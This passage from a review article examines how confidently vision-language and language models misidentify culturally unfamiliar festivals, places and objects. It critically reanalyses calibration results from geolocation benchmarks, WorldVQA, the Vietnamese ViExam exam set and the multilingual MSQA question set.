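Many of these mistakes put a familiar thing in place of an unfamiliar one. This could also explain why a model would be confident when it is wrong. Suppose a model sees flames, a crowd and a dark sky, and has to choose between Guy Fawkes Night (G) and Huobajie (H). By Bayes' rule,

$$\frac{P(G \mid \text{picture})}{P(H \mid \text{picture})} = \frac{P(\text{picture} \mid G)}{P(\text{picture} \mid H)} \times \frac{P(G)}{P(H)}$$

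If such a scene is equally likely at either festival, the first ratio on the right is 1 and only the second affects the result. If the training data contain 19 pictures of Guy Fawkes Night for every picture of Huobajie, the model should be 95% confident that the scene is Guy Fawkes Night. It would be right 95% of the time, and so perfectly calibrated, on pictures with the same mix, but just as confident and always wrong on photographs from a Yi community.

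Yu and colleagues hypothesise that a similar explanation applies to the Qwen model that kept answering Guy Fawkes Night or Burning Man. Even if they are right, a model can make such a substitution with little confidence. If five equally common festivals fit the picture equally well, for example, the model will name one of them but give each a probability of only 20%. GPT-4o's mistakes were spread over more names than the smaller Qwen model's, which may mean that no single name was its default answer.

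The other experiments support this explanation less clearly. When GPT-5 was wrong about the country and did not follow the added clue, it named India, China and Japan most often. India and China were also among the top three such answers for every other model. Irawan and colleagues suggest that these countries are overrepresented in the training data, but many of the test objects come from elsewhere in Asia, so a model that recognised only the region could reasonably guess India or China. A model that follows a flag is using a clue in the picture and may not be falling back on something familiar. On M2CQA, a model that accepts both "khanjar" and "hunting knife" has failed to rule one out, rather than replaced one with the other.

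A model's wrong answer isn't always more famous than the right one. In Nayak and colleagues' examples, GPT-4o mistook an image of Garuda, a mythical bird, for a Tibetan snow lion, which is hardly more familiar. It also called a traditional Iranian storyteller a dervish, which may be a case of choosing the better-known figure.

Substitution therefore explains the content of many wrong answers, but the experiments don't show how confident the models were in them. A model that gives Guy Fawkes Night a 30% chance, ahead of several alternatives, may write the same answer as one that gives it 95%. To tell these cases apart, researchers would have to record the probability the model assigns to the name or ask it for a confidence score, as Zhou and colleagues did for rare entities.

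## Guessing where a photograph was taken

Geolocation is the task of working out where a photograph was taken, using only the image. A model may have to name the continent, country, city or coordinates. The task is suitable for comparing regions because most photographs have one true location, so the right answer rarely depends on what people call an object, as it does when a model must label a pot used as a refrigerator. The clues include dress, buildings and shop signs, but also features that have little to do with culture, such as mountains and shadows.

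Splitting the results by region has a drawback because the region is also what the model has to guess. If nothing in a photograph of grassland distinguishes Argentina from Uruguay, the model's best guess is whichever country supplies more such photographs, just as it would choose Guy Fawkes Night over Huobajie for a fire that could be from either festival. Even a well-calibrated model will therefore look overconfident on rarely photographed countries.

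### Accuracy by region

Huang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *VLMs as GeoGuessr Masters*, tested four VLMs on Google Street View images. For their regional comparison, they took ten images from each of 60 large cities in 43 countries and grouped the countries as the United Nations does. The Western group includes the United States and Australia as well as Western Europe. The table shows how often each model named the right city.

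| Model | Western group | African group | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 82.6% | 55.8% | 26.8 |
| Gemini-1.5-Pro | 71.9% | 62.2% | 9.7 |
| LLaMA-3.2-11B | 44.4% | 24.2% | 20.2 |
| LLaVA-1.6-13B | 27.0% | 7.2% | 19.8 |
| Average | 56.5% | 37.4% | 19.1 |

GPT-4o did better than Gemini overall and in Western cities but worse in African ones, so its gap between the two regions was larger. When the models could not identify a city, they often named a famous one instead. In a separate test with equal numbers of images from ten Nigerian cities, GPT-4o answered "Lagos" 43.7% of the time, although only 10% of the images came from there, and it never named Uyo or Nnewi. The experiment can't show whether the models would have abstained if allowed, because Huang and colleagues rejected "unknown" as an answer and let the model try again up to five times.

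Country211 is a collection with 100 photographs from each of 211 countries and territories. Kadiyala, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering Cultural Representation Disparities in Vision-Language Models*, used it to test six VLMs with three kinds of question. In one, the models named the country freely. In the other two, they chose from a list in which the wrong options were either random countries or similar ones, mostly neighbours. These are the average accuracies for some of the regions:

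| Region | Free answer | Similar options | Random options |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Asia | 49.1% | 69.0% | 85.5% |
| East Asia | 43.6% | 71.6% | 83.8% |
| North America | 41.9% | 73.7% | 80.2% |
| Western Europe | 30.9% | 57.9% | 77.5% |
| Southern Africa | 20.4% | 74.2% | 74.2% |
| Central Africa | 11.8% | 57.0% | 68.2% |
| Central America | 11.1% | 69.7% | 68.0% |

Scores on photographs from Central Africa were 37 points lower than on those from South Asia with free answers, but only 12 points lower with similar options and 17 with random ones. A list of options helps most where a model would not have named the country without one.

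The models did better on photographs from South Asia than on those from Western Europe for every kind of question, so the pattern is not simply a Western bias. All six models answered "USA", "India" and "Brazil" too often, and they placed many photographs from Africa and rural South America in India. Kadiyala and colleagues suggest that these three countries are overrepresented in the training data or have more distinctive visual clues.

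Some of the lowest scores reflect naming conventions. Accuracy on Réunion, a French island, was 5.3% when models answered freely and 90.9% when they chose from a list of similar countries, probably because the answer "France" was marked wrong. Namibia's 0% on free answers is also suspicious, because the models picked it from a list of similar countries 83.4% of the time. The study used two-letter country codes as labels, and Namibia's code is "NA", which common data software reads as a missing value. Such cases would make a model look confidently wrong even if it had recognised the place.

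Regional differences persist in somewhat newer models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Qian, Chen and colleagues (2025) found in *Where on Earth?* that models scored up to 42.7% higher on street scenes from YouTube videos, mostly of Europe and America, than on scenes from Bilibili, a Chinese video site, though the two sites' videos may also differ in difficulty. The researchers also tested models on a separate set of questions about which country an image showed, after removing easy images such as those with national flags. More reasoning did not reliably help on these questions, and web search lowered GPT-4o's accuracy.

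### Stated confidence on altered photographs

Kadiyala and colleagues also asked the models for a confidence score from 0 to 100 with every answer. With these scores they could have compared confidence across regions, but they published average confidence only by model and by type of image (original, greyscale or rotated).

All the models lost accuracy on the altered images. According to the paper's text, the proprietary models also became visibly less confident, while the confidence of the open-weight models hardly changed. But a figure caption lists Gemma-3-27B, an open-weight model, among the three models most sensitive to the changes. Either way, the stated confidence of some chat models falls when a picture gets harder.

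This is weak evidence about unfamiliar places. A model can notice that a photograph has been rotated without knowing anything about the location, but a sharp colour photograph of a street in Gabon contains no such visible clue. The same objection applies to *World in a Frame*, where accuracy fell and the models' answers became more varied as the cultures combined in one picture grew further apart. The clash between cultures is also visible in the picture.

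### Low calibration errors on country and continent

The most favourable calibration figures come from *TimeSpot*, for which Wasi, Ridoy and colleagues (2026) collected 1,455 photographs from 80 countries. Models had to give each photograph's continent, country, climate, coordinates, season and time of day. The paper reports expected calibration error (ECE) for four models.

| Model | Continent accuracy | Continent ECE | Country accuracy | Country ECE |
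|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 90.5% | 0.021 | 77.3% | 0.054 |
| GPT-4o mini | 82.7% | 0.042 | 49.1% | 0.085 |
| Qwen2.5-VL 72B | 77.9% | 0.076 | 58.3% | 0.125 |
| Llama 3.2 90B | 78.1% | 0.098 | 53.5% | 0.142 |

Wasi and colleagues state that all the models are systematically overconfident. These low figures are compatible with that, but they limit how large the overconfidence can be, because a model's average confidence can't exceed its accuracy by more than its ECE. On countries, Gemini could be overconfident by at most 5.4 points and Llama by at most 14.2, so the overconfidence may be real but modest. On continents, Gemini's ECE of 0.021 is close to what chance alone could produce, since a perfectly calibrated model would probably score between 0.01 and 0.02 on a sample of this size.

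The figures also imply that confidence fell when the question got harder. GPT-4o mini's mean confidence must have been at least 78.5% on continents and at most 57.6% on countries, a drop of at least 20.8 points, while its accuracy dropped by 33.5 points. If all four models were overconfident at every level, their drops in confidence were 75% to 87% as large as their drops in accuracy. Without that assumption, the larger ECEs of Qwen and Llama are consistent with almost no drop in confidence.

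However, the paper does not explain where the confidence scores came from, which is a serious gap. The printed prompt contains instructions to answer every field "regardless of certainty" and to provide only the list of answers, with no request for a confidence score. The scores could be token probabilities, the share of repeated answers that agree, or replies to a second prompt.

The TimeSpot confidence scores seem unlikely to be confidence that the models stated in their answers. When asked whether a photograph showed morning, sunset or another phase of the day, GPT-4o mini was right 31.6% of the time with an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.051, so its mean confidence was below 37%. Qwen3-VL-235B's stated confidence on WorldVQA was far above its accuracy. If the TimeSpot scores are internal, a user can infer little from them about the confidence a chat model would state.

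### Withholding the least confident answers

Wasi and colleagues also drew risk–coverage curves for two models. To draw one, a researcher withholds every answer below some confidence threshold. Coverage is the share of answers that remain, and risk is the error rate among them. The area under the curve summarises the result, and a smaller area is better:

$$\text{RC-AUC} = \int_0^1 R(C)\,dC$$

Suppose a model names the wrong country half the time. If its confidence is unrelated to whether it is right, the risk is 50% at every level of coverage and the curve is flat. If its confidence is informative, the risk is low when only the most confident answers are kept and rises to 50% as less confident ones are added.

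The paper reports that the curves get steeper on finer-grained questions and concludes that confidence becomes less informative there. Steepness alone doesn't support that conclusion, because a curve that rises steeply towards a high error rate can mean that confidence separates right answers from wrong ones well. The areas would help settle this, but the paper defines them without reporting their values. It does report that the proprietary models had lower risk at most levels of coverage, although this may partly reflect their higher accuracy.

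### A classifier trained on Southeast Asia

Syukron, Ekaputra and Widhianingsih (2026), in *GeoSEAN*, show more clearly how confidence differs between right and wrong answers. They collected 4,850 images from 11 Southeast Asian countries and trained a small neural network on features from an unchanged CLIP model. On the held-out fifth of the images, the network named the right country 85.9% of the time, compared with 62.5% for CLIP without this training.

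The network's confidence is the internal probability it assigns to the country it chose out of the 11. Most correct answers had a confidence above 0.9. Errors were spread over lower values, but many reached 0.8 to 0.9 and some went higher. Syukron and colleagues suggest treating 0.9 as a practical threshold, but warn that the network still makes confident mistakes when countries look similar. It most often mistook Malaysia for Singapore (11% of Malaysian images), Cambodia for Thailand (10%) and Indonesia for Thailand (9%).

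This shows that confidence helped to rank the answers, but a network can rank answers well and still be poorly calibrated. Syukron and colleagues report no ECE, so this network's calibration is unknown. If it gave nearly every answer a confidence above 0.9, it would be overconfident, since its accuracy was 85.9%, even if its errors scored somewhat lower.

The result also comes from a network that had trained on roughly 200 to 350 images of each country in the test. Brunei and Timor-Leste were absent from the public collection the researchers started with, but after training they were among the five countries the network recognised most reliably, each with over 90% accuracy. They were therefore no longer unfamiliar to the network. A better test would compare CLIP's confidence before and after the training, or leave a whole country out of the training images.

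How the images were gathered may also have made the task easier. Street-level images from one source make up 394 of the 500 images from Laos and 252 of the 350 from Timor-Leste, but none of those from Thailand, Malaysia or four other countries. A network that recognised this source's style could use that alone to rule out those six countries, which are more than half of the possible answers. Syukron and colleagues removed the source from the file names, but its style is still visible in the images.

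### Coarse answers and readable signs

Confidence probably tracks accuracy more easily in geolocation than it would for a festival or a dish, partly because some of the answer sets are coarse. A model that can't choose between Peru and Bolivia can still be almost certain of South America, and TimeSpot's photographs come from only four continents. But Syukron and colleagues' network always chooses among 11 countries, so it would have to assign a photograph from Sri Lanka to one of them, possibly with high confidence.

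The other is that photographs often contain text. High confidence can be justified when a model recognises Thai script on a shop sign, even if it recognises little else in the street. In Kadiyala and colleagues' study, building exteriors and text in the local language were the most helpful clues. Wasi and colleagues tried to avoid images with a lot of text, but signs or language were still the main clue in 236 of their photographs. GPT-5-mini named the right country for 75.0% of these, compared with 52.3% of those where the main clue was natural vegetation and landscape.

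Results for Myanmar, which has its own script, fit this explanation. The six models in Kadiyala and colleagues' study averaged 61.5% on it with free answers. On TimeSpot, which also avoids landmarks, Gemini 2.5 Flash with reasoning got only 22.2%, but the sample was small (4 of 18 photographs). Text and symbols can also mislead models, as the flags added to Irawan and colleagues' pictures did. If a photograph of Huobajie has no banner or caption, a model has to know the festival itself.

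### Calibration within each region

Neither TimeSpot nor GeoSEAN reports calibration separately by region, and TimeSpot has no photographs from Africa or Oceania. TimeSpot's pooled figures could hide large calibration errors in some regions. Wasi and colleagues grouped countries by number of photographs and found that Gemini 2.5 Flash was right 60.4% of the time in countries with ten or fewer and 86.8% in those with more than 60. Countries that supplied more photographs to the benchmark probably also supplied more to the training data, which could explain the trend. Wasi and colleagues attribute it to the greater statistical noise in small samples, but noise would scatter the scores in both directions rather than consistently lower them.

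The ECE alone can't show that a model was less confident where it was less accurate. If Gemini had given every country answer a confidence of 82.7%, its ECE would still be the published 0.054, but it would be overconfident by 22 points in the countries with the fewest photographs and underconfident by 4 points in those with the most. The curves suggest that the two models they cover did vary their confidence.

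Researchers could use Kadiyala and colleagues' confidence scores to answer the question for 211 countries and territories. With 100 photographs from each, the estimates would be rough for single countries but fairly precise for regions. Sorting the answers by the country the model named, as well as by the true one, would help because a user sees only the model's answer. Someone who reads "India, 90%" needs to know how often such answers are right, and in that study the photographs the model labelled "India" included many from Africa.

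## Naming rare objects and places: the WorldVQA test

TimeSpot reports calibration without explaining where its confidence scores came from. WorldVQA, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI published in January 2026, asks chat VLMs how sure they are. The models had to name things, many of them rare, and their stated confidence was far above their accuracy. However, the paper does not break down confidence by culture, and the researchers chose the questions in a way that exaggerates the overconfidence.

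### Questions that need a specific name

The test has 3,500 questions, each about one image, in nine categories: nature, places, culture, objects, transport, entertainment, brands, sports and people. Zhou and colleagues' published examples range from the Cape of Good Hope and the ballet *Swan Lake* to a bird called the chestnut shortwing and a crystal cup from China's Warring States period. An answer has to be as specific as the label, so "dog" is wrong for a photograph of a Bichon Frise.

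The researchers excluded images with text that gave away the answer. They also discarded images that closely matched ones in two public web collections and used video screenshots instead. A model therefore had to recognise the thing itself rather than rely on having seen the same picture in training.

About 36% of WorldVQA's questions concern things specific to China. Kimi's *Introducing WorldVQA* reports 1,260 questions in Chinese and 2,240 in English. A language model grades the answers, and people agreed with its grade in 157 of the 160 cases they checked.

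### How the researchers set the difficulty

Five leading VLMs, which the paper does not name, attempted every candidate question. Zhou and colleagues discarded the questions that all five got right and sorted the rest into three tiers. They then removed some of the easy questions at random.

| Tier | Screening models that were right | Share of the final test |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | More than 3 of 5 | 31.2% |
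| Medium | 1 or 2 of 5 | 40.8% |
| Hard | None | 28.1% |

The paper does not specify how it classified questions that exactly three models got right, but they presumably count as easy. If so, the tier sizes limit the screening models' average accuracy on the final test to between 27% (0.312 × 60% + 0.408 × 20%) and 41% (0.312 × 80% + 0.408 × 40%), however many of the original questions they could answer. The paper's headline result, that no model reached 50%, is therefore partly a product of the test's design.

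To check that the hard questions were about rare things, and not just unclear pictures, the researchers ranked each name by its frequency in the vocabulary of MetaCLIP's web data. Names in easy and discarded questions clustered at the common end, while those in medium and hard questions spread further towards the rare end. Brands and people were partial exceptions, as their names leaned towards the common end. The paper shows the pattern only as fitted curves and gives no correlation figure, so it is hard to tell how much of the difficulty comes from rarity.

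### Accuracy and stated confidence

To measure calibration, Zhou and colleagues prompted each model to "give your best guess" and then asked for a confidence score from 0 to 100%. The table shows four of the five models they report, with an estimate of each one's mean confidence.

| Model | Accuracy | ECE | Slope | Mean confidence (estimated) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 | 46.3% | 37.9% | 0.550 | 84.2% |
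| Gemini 3 Pro | 47.4% | 44.0% | 0.541 | 91.4% |
| GPT-5.1 | 24.5% | 42.3% | 0.396 | 66.8% |
| Qwen3-VL-235B Instruct | 23.5% | 69.0% | 0.252 | 92.5% |

The last column is accuracy plus ECE, which equals mean confidence if the model is overconfident at every confidence level. These estimates of mean confidence could be a few points off, because the accuracies seem to come from a separate run in which the models weren't asked for their confidence. If the slope is accuracy divided by mean confidence, Gemini's accuracy in the confidence run was about 52% and its mean confidence was about 96%.

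Gemini gave a confidence of at least 95% in over 85% of cases. A model with the same accuracy that always gave 95% would have an ECE of 95 − 47.4 = 47.6 points. Gemini's ECE was only 3.6 points lower, so by this measure its confidence scores were little better than a constant 95%.

Even in the best case, Gemini's highest scores were unreliable. If all of its correct answers were among those with at least 95% confidence, they would make up 47.4 of every 85 such answers, or 56%. The other 44% would be wrong. At least 71% of all its mistakes must also have come with confidence of 95% or more. (With an accuracy of 52%, these figures would be 39% and 69%.)

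GPT-5.1 was the only model that often gave low confidence scores. Its ECE was slightly better than Gemini's, although it was right only about half as often. Kimi K2.5 had the best ECE. Its average confidence was about 17 points higher than GPT-5.1's, but its ECE was better because it gave far more correct names. Higher accuracy also explains about three-quarters of Kimi's lead over Qwen. Only its lead over Gemini, which was about equally accurate, came mainly from lower confidence.

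Reasoning before answering made little difference to Qwen's calibration. The "Thinking" version of the same model had an ECE of 64.8%, compared with 69.0% for the Instruct version.

### Scores on culture and rates of declining

The results by category use an F-score, the harmonic mean of accuracy on all questions and accuracy on the questions the model attempted. The overall figures exclude the people category because many commercial models refuse to identify people in photographs.

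| Model | Culture | Sports | All eight categories | Declined to answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 | 43.0 | 64.8 | 46.8 | 2.1% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 47.2 | 59.4 | 47.5 | 0.6% |
| GPT-5.1 | 22.5 | 45.4 | 26.7 | 16.3% |
| Qwen3-VL-235B Instruct | 22.9 | 26.1 | 23.5 | 0.0% |

On culture, all 16 models in the full comparison scored below their own average, but only by 0.3 to 5.5 points. Eleven of them scored even lower on entertainment, so the figures don't support Zhou and colleagues' description of the models as "pop-culture savvy" and weak on human heritage very well.

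Gemini's culture score was so close to its average that we could learn little about whether its confidence falls with its accuracy, even from a confidence figure for culture alone. Comparing culture with sports would be a better test, especially for Kimi K2.5, whose scores in the two categories differed by 22 points. Zhou and colleagues publicly released 506 culture questions and 142 sports questions, each labelled by language and difficulty. Researchers could run the confidence prompt on these questions and report the results by group.

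GPT-5.1 declined to answer far more often than the other three models in the table. Zhou and colleagues interpret this as a strategy of answering only when certain, but GPT-5.1 was right on only 29.3% of the questions it attempted. Its successor, GPT-5.2, declined 5.4% of the questions and was right on 29.5% of those it attempted. Overall accuracy rose from 24.5% for GPT-5.1 to 28.0% for GPT-5.2 almost entirely because GPT-5.2 attempted more questions, so it also gave more wrong answers.

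### How much of the gap comes from choosing hard questions

When researchers discard the questions that every screening model got right, they remove many correct answers and hardly any wrong ones. This can make even a perfectly calibrated model look overconfident. Suppose a model gives 1,000 answers with 95% confidence and 950 are right. If the researchers discard 900 of the right answers because other models also got them right, 50 right and 50 wrong answers remain. The model then appears overconfident by 45 points, about as much as Gemini did on WorldVQA.

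To explain the whole gap, the researchers would have had to discard a large number of questions. Let $n$ be the number of discarded questions, all answered correctly, that they would have to restore for each question they kept, so that accuracy equals mean confidence:

$$\frac{\text{accuracy} + n}{1 + n} = \text{confidence} \quad\Rightarrow\quad n = \frac{\text{confidence} - \text{accuracy}}{1 - \text{confidence}}$$

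With the estimates above, $n$ is 1.3 for GPT-5.1, 2.4 for Kimi K2.5, 5.1 for Gemini and 9.2 for Qwen. The formula assumes that a model would have the same average confidence on the restored questions. A model that is more confident on easy questions, as GPT-5.1 may be, would need more of them.

Zhou and colleagues do not report how many questions they discarded, but *SimpleVQA* (Cheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), an earlier test of factual questions about images, gives a rough comparison. It also dropped questions that all of its screening models (four) answered correctly. It removed 1,108 questions this way and ended up with 2,025, a ratio of about 0.55 to 1. If WorldVQA discarded questions at the same rate, restoring them would raise Gemini's accuracy to about 66% and reduce its overconfidence from 44 points to about 25. GPT-5.1's overconfidence would fall from 42 points to about 16. The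 true correction could be larger because WorldVQA also reduced the number of easy questions.

Selection therefore probably accounts for a substantial part of the measured overconfidence, but it doesn't explain why Gemini was so sure about the questions that remained. Fewer than 15% of its answers had confidence below 95%. Hard questions, which no screening model had answered correctly, make up 28.1% of the test. Even if all the answers below 95% were on hard questions, Gemini must have given at least 95% confidence on at least 46% of the hard questions. For medium and hard questions together, the minimum is 78%.

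Text-only models are also more overconfident on harder tests. In *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) tested 11 language models and found that most were underconfident on easy science questions but overconfident on difficult logic puzzles. They also asked the models to guess a person's age at death and estimate the probability that the guess was within a given number of years. On the hardest version, which allowed an error of only one year, average confidence was 34.2% and the true probability was 9.6%. The models' confidence was lower on this harder version, but not low enough. The difficulty is clear from the question in that task, whereas a photograph of a rare object may look no harder to identify than one of a common object.

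Commercial VLMs can be well calibrated on easier material. On MMBench, a multiple-choice test of general visual abilities, *Instinct vs. Reflection* (2026) reports an ECE of about 0.04 to 0.05 for the stated confidence of closed models, compared with 0.38 for the open Qwen2.5-VL-7B. The closed models stated lower confidence in their wrong answers, so their low ECE did not come from repeating one number close to their accuracy.

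### Best guesses and vague answers

Asking for a "best guess" discourages models from declining to answer, which probably lowers their accuracy on the questions they attempt. It may also explain why a model named an object it didn't recognise. But it doesn't explain why the model reported 95% confidence in that name, since it could have guessed and reported 10%.

The rule about specific names is a more serious problem. Zhou and colleagues note that models often answered questions on nature and culture with a general word, such as "flower", which the grader marked wrong. If a model answers "flower" with 99% confidence, the answer is true and the confidence is justified, but it counts as a confident error. The paper doesn't report how many errors were of this kind, so their contribution to the gap is unknown.

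The prompt also asks for as much detail as possible, so a model may write a long description with one name in it and then give a single score. That score could reflect its confidence in the description more than in the name. Asking only for the name and then for the probability that it is correct would avoid this problem.

### The developer's own model

Moonshot AI also makes Kimi K2.5, the best-calibrated model in the comparison. When a category had too few entities from outside China, the researchers used GPT and Kimi models to suggest more, which could favour entities covered by those models' training data. Gemini 3 Pro may also have had an advantage, because the researchers used it to check whether each image supported the expected answer. They kept only questions that passed this check and a separate one by human annotators.

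Accuracy figures from another company are similar. ByteDance Seed's *Seed2.0* lists 46.5% for Gemini 3 Flash, 44.4% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 30.2% for GPT-5.4. These are newer or smaller versions of the models Moonshot tested, so the comparison is rough. ByteDance's own Seed2.0 Lite reached 50.2% after an update in April 2026, passing 50%, which no model had reached in January. ByteDance did not report calibration, so its results can't be used to check Kimi's lead on that measure.

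Scores have continued to rise. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3*, a model card from July 2026, gives results on a "WorldVQA ForceAnswer" variant: 56.7% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, 51.0% for Kimi K3, 41.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 38.5% for GPT-5.5. The card doesn't define the variant, but the name suggests that models could not decline to answer. StepFun's *Step 3.7 Flash* (2026) reports 58.1% for its own model and 54.6% for GPT-5.5. Both could use visual search, so these scores don't measure what a model can recognise from memory.

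None of these releases reports confidence. Even if a newer model had a lower ECE, the drop might reflect only its higher accuracy. If a model with 56.7% accuracy gave 95% confidence for every answer, its ECE would be 38.3 points, almost the same as Kimi K2.5's.

### Rare things and unfamiliar cultures

An object or place can be rare in the training data without being culturally distant from the people who supplied most of that data. WorldVQA's sample questions include a video-game character called Bayle the Dread and the iPhone 17 Pro, which was only a few months old when the test came out. A model could fail on both and still know a lot about festivals in Peru. Even the culture category includes *Swan Lake*, which is famous in much of the world.

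The published data separates content by culture only into Chinese and non-Chinese. This division would mean different things for different models, because Kimi and Qwen come from Chinese companies and may have been trained on far more Chinese material than GPT or Gemini. Comparing confidence on the two groups of questions would be useful, but it would not show how confident models are about the Yi, Ethiopian or Andean traditions that have proved difficult for models in other tests.

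A text-only study does separate confidence by rarity. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) asked language models to recommend products and checked whether the recommendations were in the seller's catalogue. For Amazon products, when users' target items were unpopular, the share of recommendations in the catalogue fell by about 24 percentage points for Mistral, to 28.2%, and by 10 points for Claude, to 40.0%. Average stated confidence was essentially unchanged for both models. Results for Yelp, a site for reviewing local businesses, showed a weaker version of the same pattern. This is the pattern expected of a model whose confidence stays high on rare items, but unpopular products are no more similar to unfamiliar cultures than rare video-game characters are.

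Other measurements suggest that language models do respond internally to rarity. *TailNLG* (2026) measured perplexity, which is higher when text is harder for a model to predict. Perplexity was higher for obscure entities, such as the Turkish cartoonist Doğan Güzel, than for well-documented ones, such as London. But perplexity is not the probability that an answer is right. A rare name can be hard to predict even when the model can correctly identify the person, and the wrong answer "Guy Fawkes Night" may have very low perplexity because the phrase is familiar.

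## Vietnamese exam questions and local facts asked without images

A model that misnames something in a photograph may have misread the picture, misunderstood the question or never learned the fact. WorldVQA's results don't distinguish between these causes, but two other question sets help separate them. One contains illustrated exam questions in Vietnamese for VLMs, and the other contains questions about local facts for language models, without images.

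### Confidence on Vietnamese exams

*ViExam* (Dang, Vo and colleagues, 2025) contains 2,548 exam questions in Vietnamese, each with a picture such as a chart, a diagram or a traffic scene. A later version of the paper renames the test VMMU. The model received the question and picture together in one image and usually chose from four answers. After it answered, the researchers asked in a second message how confident it was, on a scale from 0 to 1.

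| Model | Accuracy | Mean confidence | Confidence gap (points) | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 48.7% | 96.8% | +48 | 48.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 59.9% | 93.2% | +33 | 33.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 48.3% | 76.1% | +28 | 28.5% |
| o3 | 74.1% | 56.7% | −17 | 17.7% |

The accuracies come from the first version of the paper. In the later version, Gemini's accuracy is 71.3%, which hardly fits its ECE of 33.8%. With 93.2% confidence, Gemini would be overconfident by 22 points, and its ECE could be that high only if nearly all its low-confidence answers were right. The confidence figures therefore probably belong with the earlier accuracies.

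o3, the only reasoning model of the four, had the lowest ECE, and Dang and colleagues call it the best calibrated. But almost all of its error was underconfidence. GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 were about equally accurate, yet their mean confidence differed by 21 points, so these scores depend heavily on the model as well as on the difficulty of the questions.

### How much of the exam is cultural

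Two-thirds of the questions cover mathematics, physics, chemistry, biology and IQ puzzles. The rest come from geography exams (481 questions) and driving tests (367). The driving questions depend on Vietnamese traffic rules, but the geography questions don't always need local knowledge. One shows a table of Vietnam's fish production and exports and asks which type of chart would suit the data.

The four models did best on the subjects with the most local content, averaging 72.8% on geography and 67.5% on driving, compared with 44.6% on physics. Low accuracy on the whole exam is therefore poor evidence that the models are unfamiliar with Vietnamese culture. The paper doesn't report confidence by subject.

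The study has no English or Western control for confidence either. When the researchers gave the instructions in English and left the questions in Vietnamese, the four models' average accuracy fell by only one point. They also translated some complete questions into English, but they reported confidence only for the Vietnamese originals.

Other checks suggest that the models had more trouble with the pictures than with the Vietnamese text. The models transcribed the text with an average character error rate of 6.7%. They scored 61.2% on 210 questions with pictures and 70.6% on 210 text-only questions of similar difficulty.

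In the later version, Dang and colleagues removed the pictures and told five models to answer anyway. Average accuracy fell by 21 points to 51.5%, about twice what random guessing would give. On average, 42% of a model's errors with the picture repeated the answer it had given without it. The researchers think that in these cases the model relied on its expectations and ignored the picture. But some of the matches must be coincidences, because a model that guesses wrongly twice among four options will choose the same wrong one a third of the time.

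The researchers did not ask the models to report confidence when the picture was withheld, so it is unknown whether the models would have reported that they were guessing. Gemini 3 Pro's output included 253 claims to remember a question from an exam archive, and the model was right in only 54% of those cases. The researchers could match just 56 of the questions to the source.

An earlier test used photographs from Japan but also measured mostly other skills. *Overconfidence is Key* (Groot and Valdenegro-Toro, 2024) introduced Japanese Uncertain Scenes, 39 photographs with questions about counting objects or naming the location. GPT-4V was right 51.2% of the time with a mean confidence of 62.6%, and Gemini Pro Vision was right 50.0% of the time with a mean confidence of 88.4%. Both models correctly placed one photograph in Hiroshima, but when asked how many lamps appeared in a picture of the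 city's floating lantern ceremony, both gave ranges that excluded the right number.

### Local facts in eleven languages

*MSQA* uses no images and asks only about local knowledge. Native speakers wrote its 1,064 questions from local sources in 11 languages: English, Chinese, Portuguese, Thai, Russian, Korean, French, Japanese, Malay, Indonesian and Spanish. The questions cover history, beliefs, customs, language and cultural products. One Malay question asks how many times people strike a gong at the end of a funeral custom of the Murut Kolor people. Models must write the answers themselves.

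In the calibration experiment, the researchers asked models for an answer and a confidence score from 0 to 100. The prompt told the models to recognise possible blind spots in their cultural knowledge and not to overstate what they knew. Most were still severely overconfident, and only 20% to 50% of the answers they gave with more than 90% confidence were correct.

| Model | ECE |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 (high reasoning) | 34.1 |
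| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 39.1 |
| Doubao 2.0 Lite | 56.8 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 58.9 |
| Qwen3-Next | 68.2 |

These figures are hard to reconcile with the paper's main results. Gemini 3.1 Pro answered 67.9% of the questions correctly in the main test, so it could be overconfident by at most 32.1 points, which is less than its ECE. Unless it was also badly underconfident about many right answers, its accuracy must have been lower in the calibration experiment, which may have used harder questions. DeepSeek-V3.2 likewise scored 39.0% in the main test but 18.5% in an experiment with web search.

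The way the researchers chose the questions probably adds to the overconfidence, as it did in WorldVQA. They tested each candidate question on three language models, reviewed those that the models answered correctly too often, and revised or replaced some of them.

*MSQA* doesn't show whether confidence falls as familiarity falls, because it splits accuracy by language and difficulty but reports confidence only for all questions together. Eight models averaged 54.7 on easy and medium questions and 38.9 on hard ones, but the pooled ECE can't show whether their confidence fell too. The data therefore don't establish the paper's claim that some models keep a "high-confidence style regardless of cultural familiarity".

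Comparing difficulty tiers would give results that are easier to interpret than comparing languages, because the Thai and Portuguese questions are easier than average and the Japanese ones are harder. Conventions for expressing doubt also differ between languages, and *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (2025) found that language models are sensitive to this variation. A model might therefore express less certainty in Japanese than in English because of these conventions rather than a lack of knowledge about Japan.

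### Repeated answers and web search

The researchers also asked models the same questions up to 32 times. They calculated a best score, which counts a question as right if any attempt was right, and a worst score, which counts it as wrong if any attempt was wrong. If a model always gets the same half of the questions right and the rest wrong, both scores will be 50%. If it has a 50% chance of being right on each attempt at every question, the best score will be close to 100% and the worst close to zero.

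The wide gap between the two scores shows that many answers changed between right and wrong. A stated confidence of 95% is far too high on such questions. Agreement among repeated answers could serve as a measure of confidence, but the paper doesn't test whether models stated lower confidence on the questions where their answers varied.

Web search helped only a little. GPT-5.2 and Doubao 2.0 Lite gained 4 to 5 points, and DeepSeek-V3.2 did not improve. A separate comparison tested translation as well:

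| Method | Score |
|---|---|
| Original language | 21.1 |
| English translation | 25.5 |
| Original language with web search | 25.9 |
| English translation with web search | 25.8 |

Missing knowledge is a better explanation for the score than language, because translation should have raised the score much further if language had been the main obstacle. It would also explain the weak results from searching. The researchers found direct evidence in English for only 43 of the 913 questions in other languages.

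### Changing the language but not the question

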